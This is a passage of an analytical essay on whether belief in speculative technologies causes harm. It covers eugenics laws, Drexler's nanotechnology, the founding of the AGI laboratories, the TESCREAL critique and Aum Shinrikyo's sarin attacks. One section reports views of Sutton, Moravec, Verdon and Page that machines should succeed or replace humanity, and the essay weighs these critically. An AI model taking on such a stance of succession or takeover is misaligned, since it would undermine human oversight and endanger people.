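The calculations did have some effect on other people. In the summer of 1930 Britain's Eugenics Society was campaigning to legalise voluntary sterilisation, and its president called Fisher's 17 per cent figure "one of the chief weapons at our disposal". Then Tredgold and other doctors attacked the figure. By October Fisher was complaining that most of the campaign committee would be afraid to mention it, and the next edition of their pamphlet left it out.

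In July 1931 the House of Commons rejected the Society's bill by 167 votes to 89, with Labour members casting 130 of the votes against. Aylward and McGuire report that opponents doubted whether people classed as mentally deficient could knowingly consent, and that they also objected to the bill's class politics. Nobody can say how many votes the arithmetic changed, but it had already deprived the campaign of its favourite argument. That is a larger effect than Weizenbaum's warning about debates over feasibility would suggest.

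### What the laws did

American eugenicists were more successful. Indiana passed the country's first sterilisation law in 1907. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one and allowed the state to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman living in one of its institutions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", referring to Buck, her mother and her infant daughter, who later made the honour roll at school. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) says that testimony from geneticists helped to secure the ruling.

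About two-thirds of American states passed such laws, according to a historian cited in Paul's *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* (2016). *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* reports that American institutions sterilised 18,552 people classed as insane between 1907 and 1940, half of them in California. This count excludes other groups, such as people whom officials called feeble-minded. Historians usually put the total for the century at 60,000 or more.

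Germany went much further with its law of July 1933, which made sterilisation compulsory for some groups. *Modern Tendencies in Eugenics* lists these as people who had had an attack of one of the more common forms of insanity, severe alcoholics, people with hereditary physical defects, and people with more than a mild mental deficiency. They could avoid the operation only by staying in hospital until they were too old to have children. Historians commonly estimate that German doctors had sterilised about 400,000 people by 1945. The regime also murdered disabled people, and Aylward and colleagues write that the earlier eugenic measures, which geneticists had backed, opened the path to genocide.

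Democracies also passed compulsory sterilisation laws. Paul lists all the Scandinavian countries among the states that did so between 1933 and 1940. Sweden's law allowed sterilisation without the patient's consent until 1975, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*.

Governments passed many of these laws more than fifteen years after Punnett's calculation. Paul thinks the Depression probably led many eugenicists to prefer sterilisation to keeping people in institutions. Sterilised inmates could go home, so a government could save money within a year, regardless of how common the gene would be in the year 4000.

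The savings make it harder to say how much of the harm came from the eugenic belief, since some officials may have cared only about the budget. But a wish to save money doesn't explain why legislators chose people with supposedly hereditary conditions, or why American lawyers wanted geneticists to testify. The evidence that a belief changed a decision is better here than in the cases of O'Neil's calculation about future lives or Lanier's credit ratings.

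The eugenicist Fisher was one of the most important statisticians of the twentieth century and helped found modern evolutionary theory, yet after the war many scientists and historians dismissed interwar eugenics as an obsession of cranks and third-rate scientists. Paul notes that the Dewey library classification placed eugenics among the biological sciences from 1911 until the 1950s. Anyone who had judged the eugenicists by their credentials, as people do in Weizenbaum's parable, would have taken them seriously.

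Geneticists also had a chance to object in public. In 1934 a rabbit breeder named E. C. Richardson asked Britain's Genetical Society to speak out against Nazi claims about "Jewish blood". The society's president, J. B. S. Haldane, privately agreed with him but feared that a protest would split the members. They voted ten to five against letting their committee comment on heredity in the press. The members wanted to keep their science out of politics, much as later academics wanted to keep away from transhumanists. Aylward and colleagues think a statement from the society would hardly have influenced Hitler, but might have made it harder for eugenicists elsewhere to claim that genetics supported their views.

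### Julian Huxley's two causes

Julian Huxley, who introduced the word "transhumanism" in its modern sense, was one of the campaigners. In 1927 he signed a letter urging members of the Genetical Society to join the Eugenics Society, and in 1930 he promoted sterilisation in the national press. When the 17 per cent figure became an embarrassment, Carlos Blacker, the Eugenics Society's general secretary, asked Huxley to mention it as little as possible.

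Historians usually class Huxley as a reform eugenicist, one who rejected much of the movement's class and racial prejudice. But he still supported eugenics when he wrote about transhumanism in the 1950s. Paul names him among the scientists who argued in the 1950s and 1960s that the existing system, in which people had children as they pleased, urgently needed to change.

Some critics therefore regard transhumanism as eugenics under a new name, and Gebru and Torres extend the charge to today's AI movement. Transhumanists reply that they want people to decide for themselves. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement of the movement's views that Bostrom largely wrote, condemns both the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and their assumptions about race and class.

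Transhumanism also has other roots. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, quotes an essay in which Jones traces the movement to the British scientific left between the wars and to Russian mystics who hoped to resurrect the dead. One of the left-wing sources is a 1923 pamphlet in which Trotsky expected the human species to undergo "artificial selection" after the revolution. Prisco accepts this part of Jones's account.

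Appealing to choice separates transhumanists from the American and German laws, but not from Huxley, because the British bill was also for voluntary sterilisation. Some people wanted the operation. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the Eugenics Society's files for 1930 to 1936. One came from a Mr H, who had read an article by Huxley in the *Daily Mail*. He and the youngest of his six children had deformed hands and feet, and he wanted no more children. Members of the Society's council paid for his operation, and Blacker, with his permission, used his story in the campaign.

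A better test is how an advocate would treat people who refuse. Fisher had always insisted on consent, but in 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the Nazis. In it he said that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock, especially by eliminating "manifest defectives", and that in von Verschuer's position he would have supported them too. By this test, transhumanists who would let anybody decline an enhancement without penalty are very different from Fisher, even if they also want humanity to take charge of its evolution. Whatever they say about choice, those who think that letting people decline would do society too much harm are much more like him.

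### A machine that could copy itself

Eugenicists could use an operation that surgeons already knew how to perform, but the advocates of molecular nanotechnology had no machine. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, which would make manufacturing extremely cheap. Drexler also hoped for tiny machines that could repair the body's cells.

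Eric Drexler warned that self-copying assemblers could be dangerous. If an assembler could copy itself in a thousand seconds, 36 doublings in ten hours would produce more than 68 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material. The idea of escaped machines turning the living world into copies of themselves became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy raised the same fear in 2000.

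Drexler's multiplication is right, but like Good's argument about the intelligence explosion, it assumes a machine that nobody had built. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, made the best-known attack on its feasibility in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need several tiny arms to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction, but the arms would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for them. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The atoms would also stick to the arms, so the arms couldn't release them, which he called the problem of sticky fingers.

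Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that molecular machines that build things must be possible because living cells contain ribosomes, which build proteins by joining small molecules in a specified order. *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between the two men in December 2003. Smalley pointed out that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and asked how anything like them could make steel or a computer chip. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and would bring molecules together mechanically, as in a tiny factory. Smalley thought Drexler was treating the problem as ordinary engineering and ignoring the chemistry. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

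Smalley had a good argument against an assembler with fingers, but it was much less effective against Drexler's later designs. Drexler's example of a molecular machine was also good, but it doesn't work the way his proposed machines would. Jones explains why this difference matters in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*. Inside a cell, molecules jostle constantly, surfaces are very sticky, and water is so viscous at this scale that moving parts have almost no momentum. Living things exploit these conditions, for example by letting molecules fold and assemble themselves, whereas Drexler wanted to apply the principles of mechanical engineering to chemistry.

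### What the vision changed

By then, governments had begun to spend heavily on nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. In December 2003, in the same week as the exchange of letters, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

Very little of this concerned assemblers. Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology and visions of the future (part 2)* (2007) describes the first commercial products as particles for sunscreens and coatings for stain-resistant fabrics. Jones attributes the government's interest to the money nanotechnology might bring, and mentions the Initiative's notorious forecast that the market for nanotechnology products would reach a trillion dollars by 2015. He adds that, on a cynical view, companies in the unfashionable speciality chemicals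 business could use the new label to raise their share prices.

The Act also ordered a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, but didn't mention assemblers. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, nonetheless considered Drexler's proposals in its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict what speed, error rate or efficiency such manufacturing could achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory with experiments. The review was more or less the inquiry that Nordmann wanted.

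In Britain, the debate began with fears raised by ETC, a small campaigning group that had fought genetically modified crops. ETC objected that scientists were now meddling with the atomic structure of matter. Prince Charles repeated its concerns in newspaper articles in 2003 and 2004, and headlines about grey goo followed. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent report. Their report, published in 2004, found no evidence that such self-replicating machines were on their way. It recommended research and regulation to address a different danger, that very small particles might be more toxic than larger amounts of the same substance.

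Jones thinks the government may well have commissioned the report because of the prince. If so, public alarm partly inspired by an improbable danger led officials to examine a likely one, which is the opposite of the distraction Nordmann worried about. But Jones regrets that people then argued about toxicity and largely stopped asking how nanotechnology might change society.

Drexler himself was retreating from grey goo. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular factory could sit on a desktop, with its machinery fixed in place and dependent on specially prepared chemicals. Nobody would need to build a machine that could survive outdoors, and building one would take deliberate, difficult work. They thought the greater worry was someone using the factories to make weapons. They had an obvious motive for saying this, since grey goo was giving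 their field a bad name, but the engineering argument is sensible, because a machine can't spread on its own if people have to supply its materials.

It is hard to know how much of the government funding for nanotechnology was due to Drexler's vision. He had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but governments also wanted new industries and feared falling behind other countries. Drexler certainly did not get much of the funding for assemblers. The scientists who were funded had reason to distance themselves from him, because his ideas made their work sound like science fiction and frightened the public.

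Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025, but Soft Machines describes Drexler's vision of molecular assemblers as still largely unrealised. Many of its supporters blame a conservative scientific establishment for diverting nanotechnology funding to ordinary materials science. Jones finds this unconvincing, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong would greatly help a scientist's career, and disputes in America didn't constrain researchers in China. His reply is strong but incomplete, since researchers in other countries also compete for grants and read the same journals. Jones thinks the early advocates underestimated the practical difficulties and may have learned the wrong lesson from biology.

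Other researchers built things on this scale by following biology more closely. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel prize in chemistry for molecular motors, and Ned Seeman founded the field of building precise structures from DNA. The particles that carried messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech vaccines came from research on delivering cancer drugs to the right cells. Some believers now expect advanced AI to develop Drexler's version. Jones says this would be plausible if politics were the only obstacle, but AI may not help if the design itself is mistaken.

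### Why only one of them ruined lives

The harm from pursuing nanotechnology was small, and its advocates never gained power over anyone's body. Investors who believed the trillion-dollar forecast may have lost money, and violent opponents of the technology later sent bombs to researchers.

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology had friends in government. At a conference on Drexler's ideas in 2005, Jones met internet millionaires, senior people from the defence industry and a few congressmen. Congress had also been generous to the wider field. But nanotechnologists wanted the state to pay for research, whereas eugenicists wanted it to decide who could have children. Funding a mistaken research programme wastes money, but a government that adopts a mistaken theory about which of its citizens are defective can do much more harm, especially if those citizens live in its institutions and cannot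 leave.

It also needs a way to act on the theory. Eugenicists had one, because surgeons could already sterilise people cheaply and reliably. Even if legislatures had passed laws in favour of assemblers, nobody would have had an assembler to use.

Organised opposition also mattered, and the best evidence is Britain. Its eugenicists had much the same beliefs as the Americans, the same sterilisation operation and at least equally distinguished scientists. But they faced a hostile medical press and a Labour Party that voted heavily against their bill, and they never got a sterilisation law. Opposition had earlier failed to stop the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which the eugenicists had lobbied for and which let the authorities keep people in institutions indefinitely.

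By contrast, opponents of nanotechnology organised before much of the technology existed. Greenpeace and other large environmental groups stayed mostly neutral, partly because they hoped for better solar cells and cleaner water. The opposition probably deserves little credit for stopping assemblers, since nobody knew how to make them.

The failure of molecular nanotechnology was also easier to see than that of eugenics. In 2025, anyone could see that the assemblers had not been built. But a legislator who voted for sterilisation in 1930 could never find out whether it would halve the frequency of a rare gene, because that would take 2,500 years. He could see only that surgeons were performing the operations and that the institution had free beds.

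Eugenics is an imperfect analogy for a technology that nobody can build. Unlike the inert herb, sterilisation did to the patient exactly what surgeons said it would. It failed only to produce the promised population, and the harm came from the sterilisation itself. Eugenics is therefore poor evidence that belief in an impossible machine will cause suffering. Molecular nanotechnology is a closer analogy, and belief in it did little damage.

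Eugenics is better evidence about people who promise something great and already have a working tool, even if the tool does little to fulfill the promise. For believers in superhuman AI, the tool would be the software they can already sell, such as the hiring and sentencing programs that worry O'Neil. A critic who uses the analogy has to show that the promise leads institutions to use this software on people who cannot refuse it.

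## What have believers in superhuman AI done with money and influence?

Timnit Gebru remembers when a computer scientist could avoid people who believed in superhuman AI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Émile Torres, she says that they were a fringe ten years earlier, and that many researchers laughed when Elon Musk compared AI to the devil. Torres, who belonged to the movement then, remembers that its members struggled to interest powerful people or eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Researchers who dismissed the believers suffered no consequences at the time. By 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning about superhuman AI, and believers ran some of the best-funded companies in the field.

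### How DeepMind found its first money

These companies usually call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed definition, but OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Torres says the AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined the term in 2007, but Goertzel, in a passage reprinted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), credits his former colleague Shane Legg.

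Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later he told the website LessWrong that AI, the technology he was trying to build, was his "number 1 risk for this century".

In 2010, few investors wanted to back a company with no product and a goal most experts thought absurd. Legg and Hassabis went to that year's Singularity Summit to look for an investor. Yudkowsky's institute had started the conference in 2006 with help from Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Hassabis both spoke there and met Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Musk invested later, and Google bought the company in 2014.

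Hassabis has told interviewers that he caught Thiel's attention by talking about chess. That detail depends on his memory, unlike the conference and the investment. Thiel already took DeepMind's goal seriously, so its founders could skip the argument for it, which would have ended most meetings with investors.

### OpenAI and the quarrel with Larry Page

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In May he told Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Musk's later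 lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

Yudkowsky wanted work on AGI stopped, but in February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai", and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman was looking back over seven years and may have been teasing, so his remark is weak evidence about one decision. His blog post is better evidence, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed and it repeats the argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spent years making. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to start the work they were meant to prevent.

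Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates the conversation to 2015. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives a stronger version, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived.

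Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", but part of it has better support than Musk's word. In a book published in 2017, long before the lawsuit, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark described hearing the two men argue about digital life and reported the accusation of speciesism. Musk's account is the only source for the remark about extinction. He had an obvious interest in appearing as humanity's defender, and according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, OpenAI's lawyer showed the court documents that contradicted parts of his testimony.

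The quarrel alone can't explain the founding of OpenAI. Courthouse News reports that the quarrel made Musk worry about Google's advantage, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. Altman's email gives much the same reason and doesn't mention an insult.

According to Roytburg, the founders realised by 2017 that they needed more money than donors would give them, and discussed a for-profit arm. Musk wanted majority control, lost a power struggle with Altman and left in 2018. Quartz (2026) reports that he told the court, "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to," but acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit. Altman's defence, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), was that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop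 safe and powerful AI.

### Anthropic and the more careless rival

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to focus on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to Yudkowsky's institute, led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, led the second, which raised $580 million, including about $500 million from his companies.

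Gebru said in July 2023 that most of Anthropic's money came from Bankman-Fried. He had supplied about 70 per cent of its first two funding rounds, but by then Google and ordinary venture capitalists had put in hundreds of millions more. After those first rounds, which believers funded, most of the money came from investors seeking a return.

In Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, Torres argues that fear of superhuman AI can speed up its development, because each group of worried builders thinks the others are less responsible and so tries to finish first. Altman's email about Google fits this explanation. The same reasoning can justify racing indefinitely, because people who expect disaster only from careless builders can nearly always find someone more careless than themselves.

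Gebru describes a cycle in which the same people panic about one laboratory and found another. Her latest example is Musk, who she says signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause and announced xAI the next day. He actually registered the company earlier that month and announced it in July, but the correct dates don't reflect much better on him.

### Would profit have produced the race anyway?

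Companies and researchers had reasons to develop AI that did not depend on expecting a superhuman machine. Google, for example, wanted better search results and advertisements. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies bid for their services. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who scorns predictions of doom, to run a laboratory. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

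Companies may also have talked about AGI to sell their products. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and that it later became "central to their marketing efforts". A company with a chatbot can raise more money by calling it a step towards a machine that will do everyone's job.

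But profit does not explain the early years well. DeepMind and OpenAI spent heavily on general systems when nobody was buying any. Google, which did want profits, had built a chatbot but did not release it until ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed its managers. So the believers probably started the race some years earlier than it would otherwise have begun, and set its goal. Ordinary competition would eventually have produced much of the same software, and it explains far better than any belief why so many companies joined after 2022.

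### What the spending does

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) records Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, in April 2025. The round was the largest a private technology start-up had ever raised, and its explicit purpose was to fund AGI research.

Those sums now look small. After the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies planned a combined $725 billion or so of capital spending in 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

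Even if these revenue figures are somewhat too high, customers are buying programs that work and that they find worth paying for. They will still have these programs if superhuman AI never arrives. Critics who discuss only the harm of pursuing superhuman AI leave out this benefit.

However, the four companies plan to spend more than five times what the two laboratories would earn in a year at that rate. The comparison is crude, because the four have many other customers, but it suggests that much of the construction still depends on expectations. If the expectations are wrong, much of the loss will fall on shareholders, who accepted that risk when they invested. People who live near a data centre and compete with it for electricity did not agree to take the risk.

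It is also hard to say how much of the spending is due to belief in superhuman AI. A manager at Amazon may approve a data centre because customers are waiting for computing capacity. As sales grow, customer demand becomes a better explanation for new data centres, even if only believers would have paid for the first ones.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres made the fullest case against the believers in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. The paper uses the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe and re-engineering it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), its central claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and descend from eugenics through transhumanism.

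Gebru and Torres use leading figures' writings, investigative reports on funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They say that the ideologies share origins, members, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ. They list rich supporters, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They don't claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and the notes to Globaia's guide stress that many of these people don't realize how close they are to the ideologies.

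All four harms Jaiswal describes would occur even if AGI failed. The first is that a system meant to do everything cannot be tested properly. A manufacturer can test a pacemaker because its purpose is known, but nobody can list all the uses of a general system, so nobody can say that it has passed. This is the best of the four arguments because it connects the goal of building a general system with a property of the product. However, a hospital could still test the same system for one job, such as summarising patients' notes.

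The second harm is the energy and data that very large models consume. Gebru and Torres say that marginalised groups suffer most from the environmental damage and the models' unsafe output.

They also argue that companies avoid responsibility by describing their products as if they were human. Lanier said much the same about translators. Gebru's example is the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. This is serious harm to people who gained very little from the product. But social media companies, which weren't trying to build AGI, also hired Kenyans to look at horrible material all day, and cheap labour explains both cases.

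Finally, they say that companies use talk of safety to present themselves as humanity's guardians while they sell unsafe products and gather power. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a survey of speculation about AI, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) observes that leading companies warn about AGI and then argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to develop it. Such a rule would protect them from smaller rivals. Altman did propose licensing to the US Senate in 2023. A year later, however, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, so a company's support for regulation seems to depend heavily on what the rules require.

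Grba's other examples are less convincing. He says that existential risk scholars may waste resources on wrong speculations, overlook real dangers and invent harmful remedies. His main example of a harmful remedy comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper on a world in which many individuals could each destroy civilisation. Bostrom considers making everybody wear a "freedom tag" whose cameras and microphones would let officials watch them constantly. The idea is appalling, but Grba names no government that adopted it. Grba also cites Bankman-Fried's fraud, which ruined people. Bankman-Fried wanted money for causes that included AI safety, but someone could commit the same fraud for any other cause or for none.

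### The replies

The most common objection is that the acronym TESCREAL groups together people who disagree with each other. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan admits that the two men share assumptions an outsider would find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them.

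Brennan also says that Torres has found little evidence of extreme behaviour, and that believers raise funds, join governments and learn how to talk to journalists, as members of other movements do. This is a fair answer to the charge that they would sacrifice living people for imaginary future ones, but a weaker one to the thesis about the race, because Brennan's list leaves out the founding of the laboratories.

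James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied from the political left. They compare the acronym to a conspiracy theory about a cabal of Silicon Valley elites and call it an excuse for lazy scholarship. They want the left to have its own hopeful vision of technology rather than leave the future to billionaires. They made the case again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) and asked whether the label was useful. Hughes is a counterexample to part of the thesis, since he has been a prominent transhumanist for decades and is a socialist critic of the rich.

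The charge of conspiracy theory is unfair to the part of the thesis about money and personal connections, because the evidence includes a public meeting where Legg and Hassabis spoke. The charge is fairer against the part about intellectual ancestry, because a link to Julian Huxley does not show what a programmer at OpenAI wants. Gebru and Torres also have more recent evidence of prejudice, such as a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. Grba complains that Bostrom's 2023 apology did not withdraw the email's central claim about race and intelligence. That is a good reason to think worse of Bostrom, but it does not show why people built ChatGPT.

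*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests as a compromise that nearly everyone can agree with the general concept of AI safety, while the TESCREAL critique applies to one conception of it, which gives AGI a special place in human history. A critic can reject that conception without accusing everyone who works on safety of bad faith.

### People who want machines to take over

Believers in superhuman AI disagree most clearly about whether it should succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession". "We should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it," he said, and he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

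Sutton thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government to stop it, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will come to hold the most power. The last step is doubtful, because less intelligent people often have power over more intelligent ones, though a large enough difference in intelligence might matter more. Even if succession is inevitable, we need not welcome it, and it may be worth delaying, as death is.

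Others have been blunter. Torres quotes an article in which Hans Moravec describes himself as cheerfully concluding that "the human race is in its last century" and suggesting how to help the process along. When asked whether preserving the light of consciousness required humanity to survive, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads an online movement for faster AI development, said no, and that he was working on "transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter". Torres also quotes Page as calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but those words come from Tegmark, who was summarizing Page's position in the 2017 book.

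Many of their opponents also come from the movement or circles close to it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for closing the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and for building powerful tools instead. Yudkowsky also opposes them, and Musk told the court that Page's indifference to extinction was insane. Gebru and Torres also oppose succession, so they agree on this with several of the people they criticise.

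The idea that machines should succeed humanity would harm people mainly if it were carried out. Before then, it could lead to carelessness, since an engineer who would be content for machines to replace humanity has less reason to delay a dangerous machine. That is a plausible worry about anyone in charge of a laboratory, but nobody has pointed to a decision that Page or Sutton made for this reason.

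### Safety research and the calls to slow down

Believers also founded the study of how to control superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes were working on it when most computer scientists thought it was ridiculous, and donors from effective altruism paid for much of the early research. People who expect superhuman AI see this research as the movement's main achievement. Gebru's institute, DAIR, regards the companies' talk of safety as a way to evade accountability.

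One result of this research supports both views. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Dario Amodei, published a method of training a program by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted programs to pursue goals that nobody could write down exactly. OpenAI later used this safety technique to make a language model follow instructions, which made it much more useful and led to ChatGPT, the product that set off the race.

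In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the same month with a warning that AI could kill all humans. In October recently departed employees were among those who testified at a New York City Council hearing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

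Grba's argument about licences would also apply here, since the leading firms would gain most from an agreed pace. A more sympathetic reader would say that a frightened executive who could not slow down alone would write the same essay. The essay fits both readings, so it is more useful to look at what the companies have given up. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model after internal safety tests, which must have cost it sales. But in February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

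## How often has such belief ended in violence?

Most people who fear superhuman AI respond by writing essays, resigning or asking governments for rules, as worried executives and researchers did in September 2026. But a few people with strong beliefs about a coming catastrophe or technology have attacked others. Some used advanced science to prepare for the future they foresaw, and some attacked scientists to prevent it. Such violence is the clearest form of harm from pursuit, because it injures people whether or not the attackers were right about the future.

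### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1980s, Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher, founded a group in Tokyo that became Aum Shinrikyo. He taught a mixture of Buddhism, Hinduism and Christian prophecy, and predicted that a world war would kill most of humanity around the end of the century, but that his followers would survive and build a better society. Several of his followers were science graduates from good universities. Members paid for headsets that were supposed to match their brainwaves to his.

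Many of the group's weapons projects were absurd. Members visited the Nikola Tesla Museum in Belgrade to look for a machine that could cause earthquakes, and searched for uranium on a sheep station they had bought in Western Australia. They planned to make a thousand rifles but finished hardly any. They also released bacteria in Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill.

However, one of Aum's chemists made the nerve agent sarin. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, eventually killing eight people, and on Tokyo subway trains on 20 March 1995. The second attack killed 14 people, one of whom died 25 years later, and injured thousands. In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues compared such groups to Russian roulette, because most attempts fail but a group with time to keep trying may succeed. An observer who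 judged Aum by its unworkable earthquake machine would have badly underestimated the group.

The police had reasons to investigate Aum that had nothing to do with advanced science. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of Aum members, disappeared with his wife and baby son. Relatives found an Aum badge in the flat, but the local police did not pursue the group. Members had murdered all three. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a local man, although the gas had gravely injured his wife. They later found chemical traces of sarin near an Aum compound and planned raids for 22 March 1995. Aum's leaders expected a raid and, hoping to disrupt it, attacked the subway on 20 March.

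Official and scholarly inquiries give several reasons for the delay. In October 1995 the staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that American intelligence agencies had hardly noticed Aum, although it had operated in the United States and Russia. A CIA official told the senators that nobody wanted the agency looking into religious groups. Scholars of the Japanese response, including the religious studies specialist Ian Reader, point to the legal protection of religious organisations and to memories of the state persecuting them before 1945. Each prefecture also had its own police force, and Japan had no law against making sarin.

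A detective could have thought the prophecies silly and still investigated the badge, so that opinion was not the main reason the authorities failed.

Some outsiders even denied the danger. In May 1995 four Americans, including two scholars of religion, flew to Japan at Aum's expense because they feared that the police were persecuting a minority faith. One of them told reporters that the group could not have made the sarin, basing this on photographs and documents that Aum had supplied. Such a judgment deserves little weight when the person making it knows no chemistry and has seen only evidence chosen by the suspects.

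*Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (Ian Reader, 2000) traces the killing to events inside Aum Shinrikyo. A follower died during religious exercises in 1988, and the leaders hid the death. In 1989 they murdered another member who knew about it and wanted to leave. Asahara taught that an enlightened teacher could kill someone for the victim's own spiritual good. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament and lost humiliatingly, and his prophecies grew darker. If Reader is right, the first murder was committed to cover up the earlier death, not because of the forecast of a world war, though the forecast made the later attacks easier to justify.

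### Opponents who believed the promises

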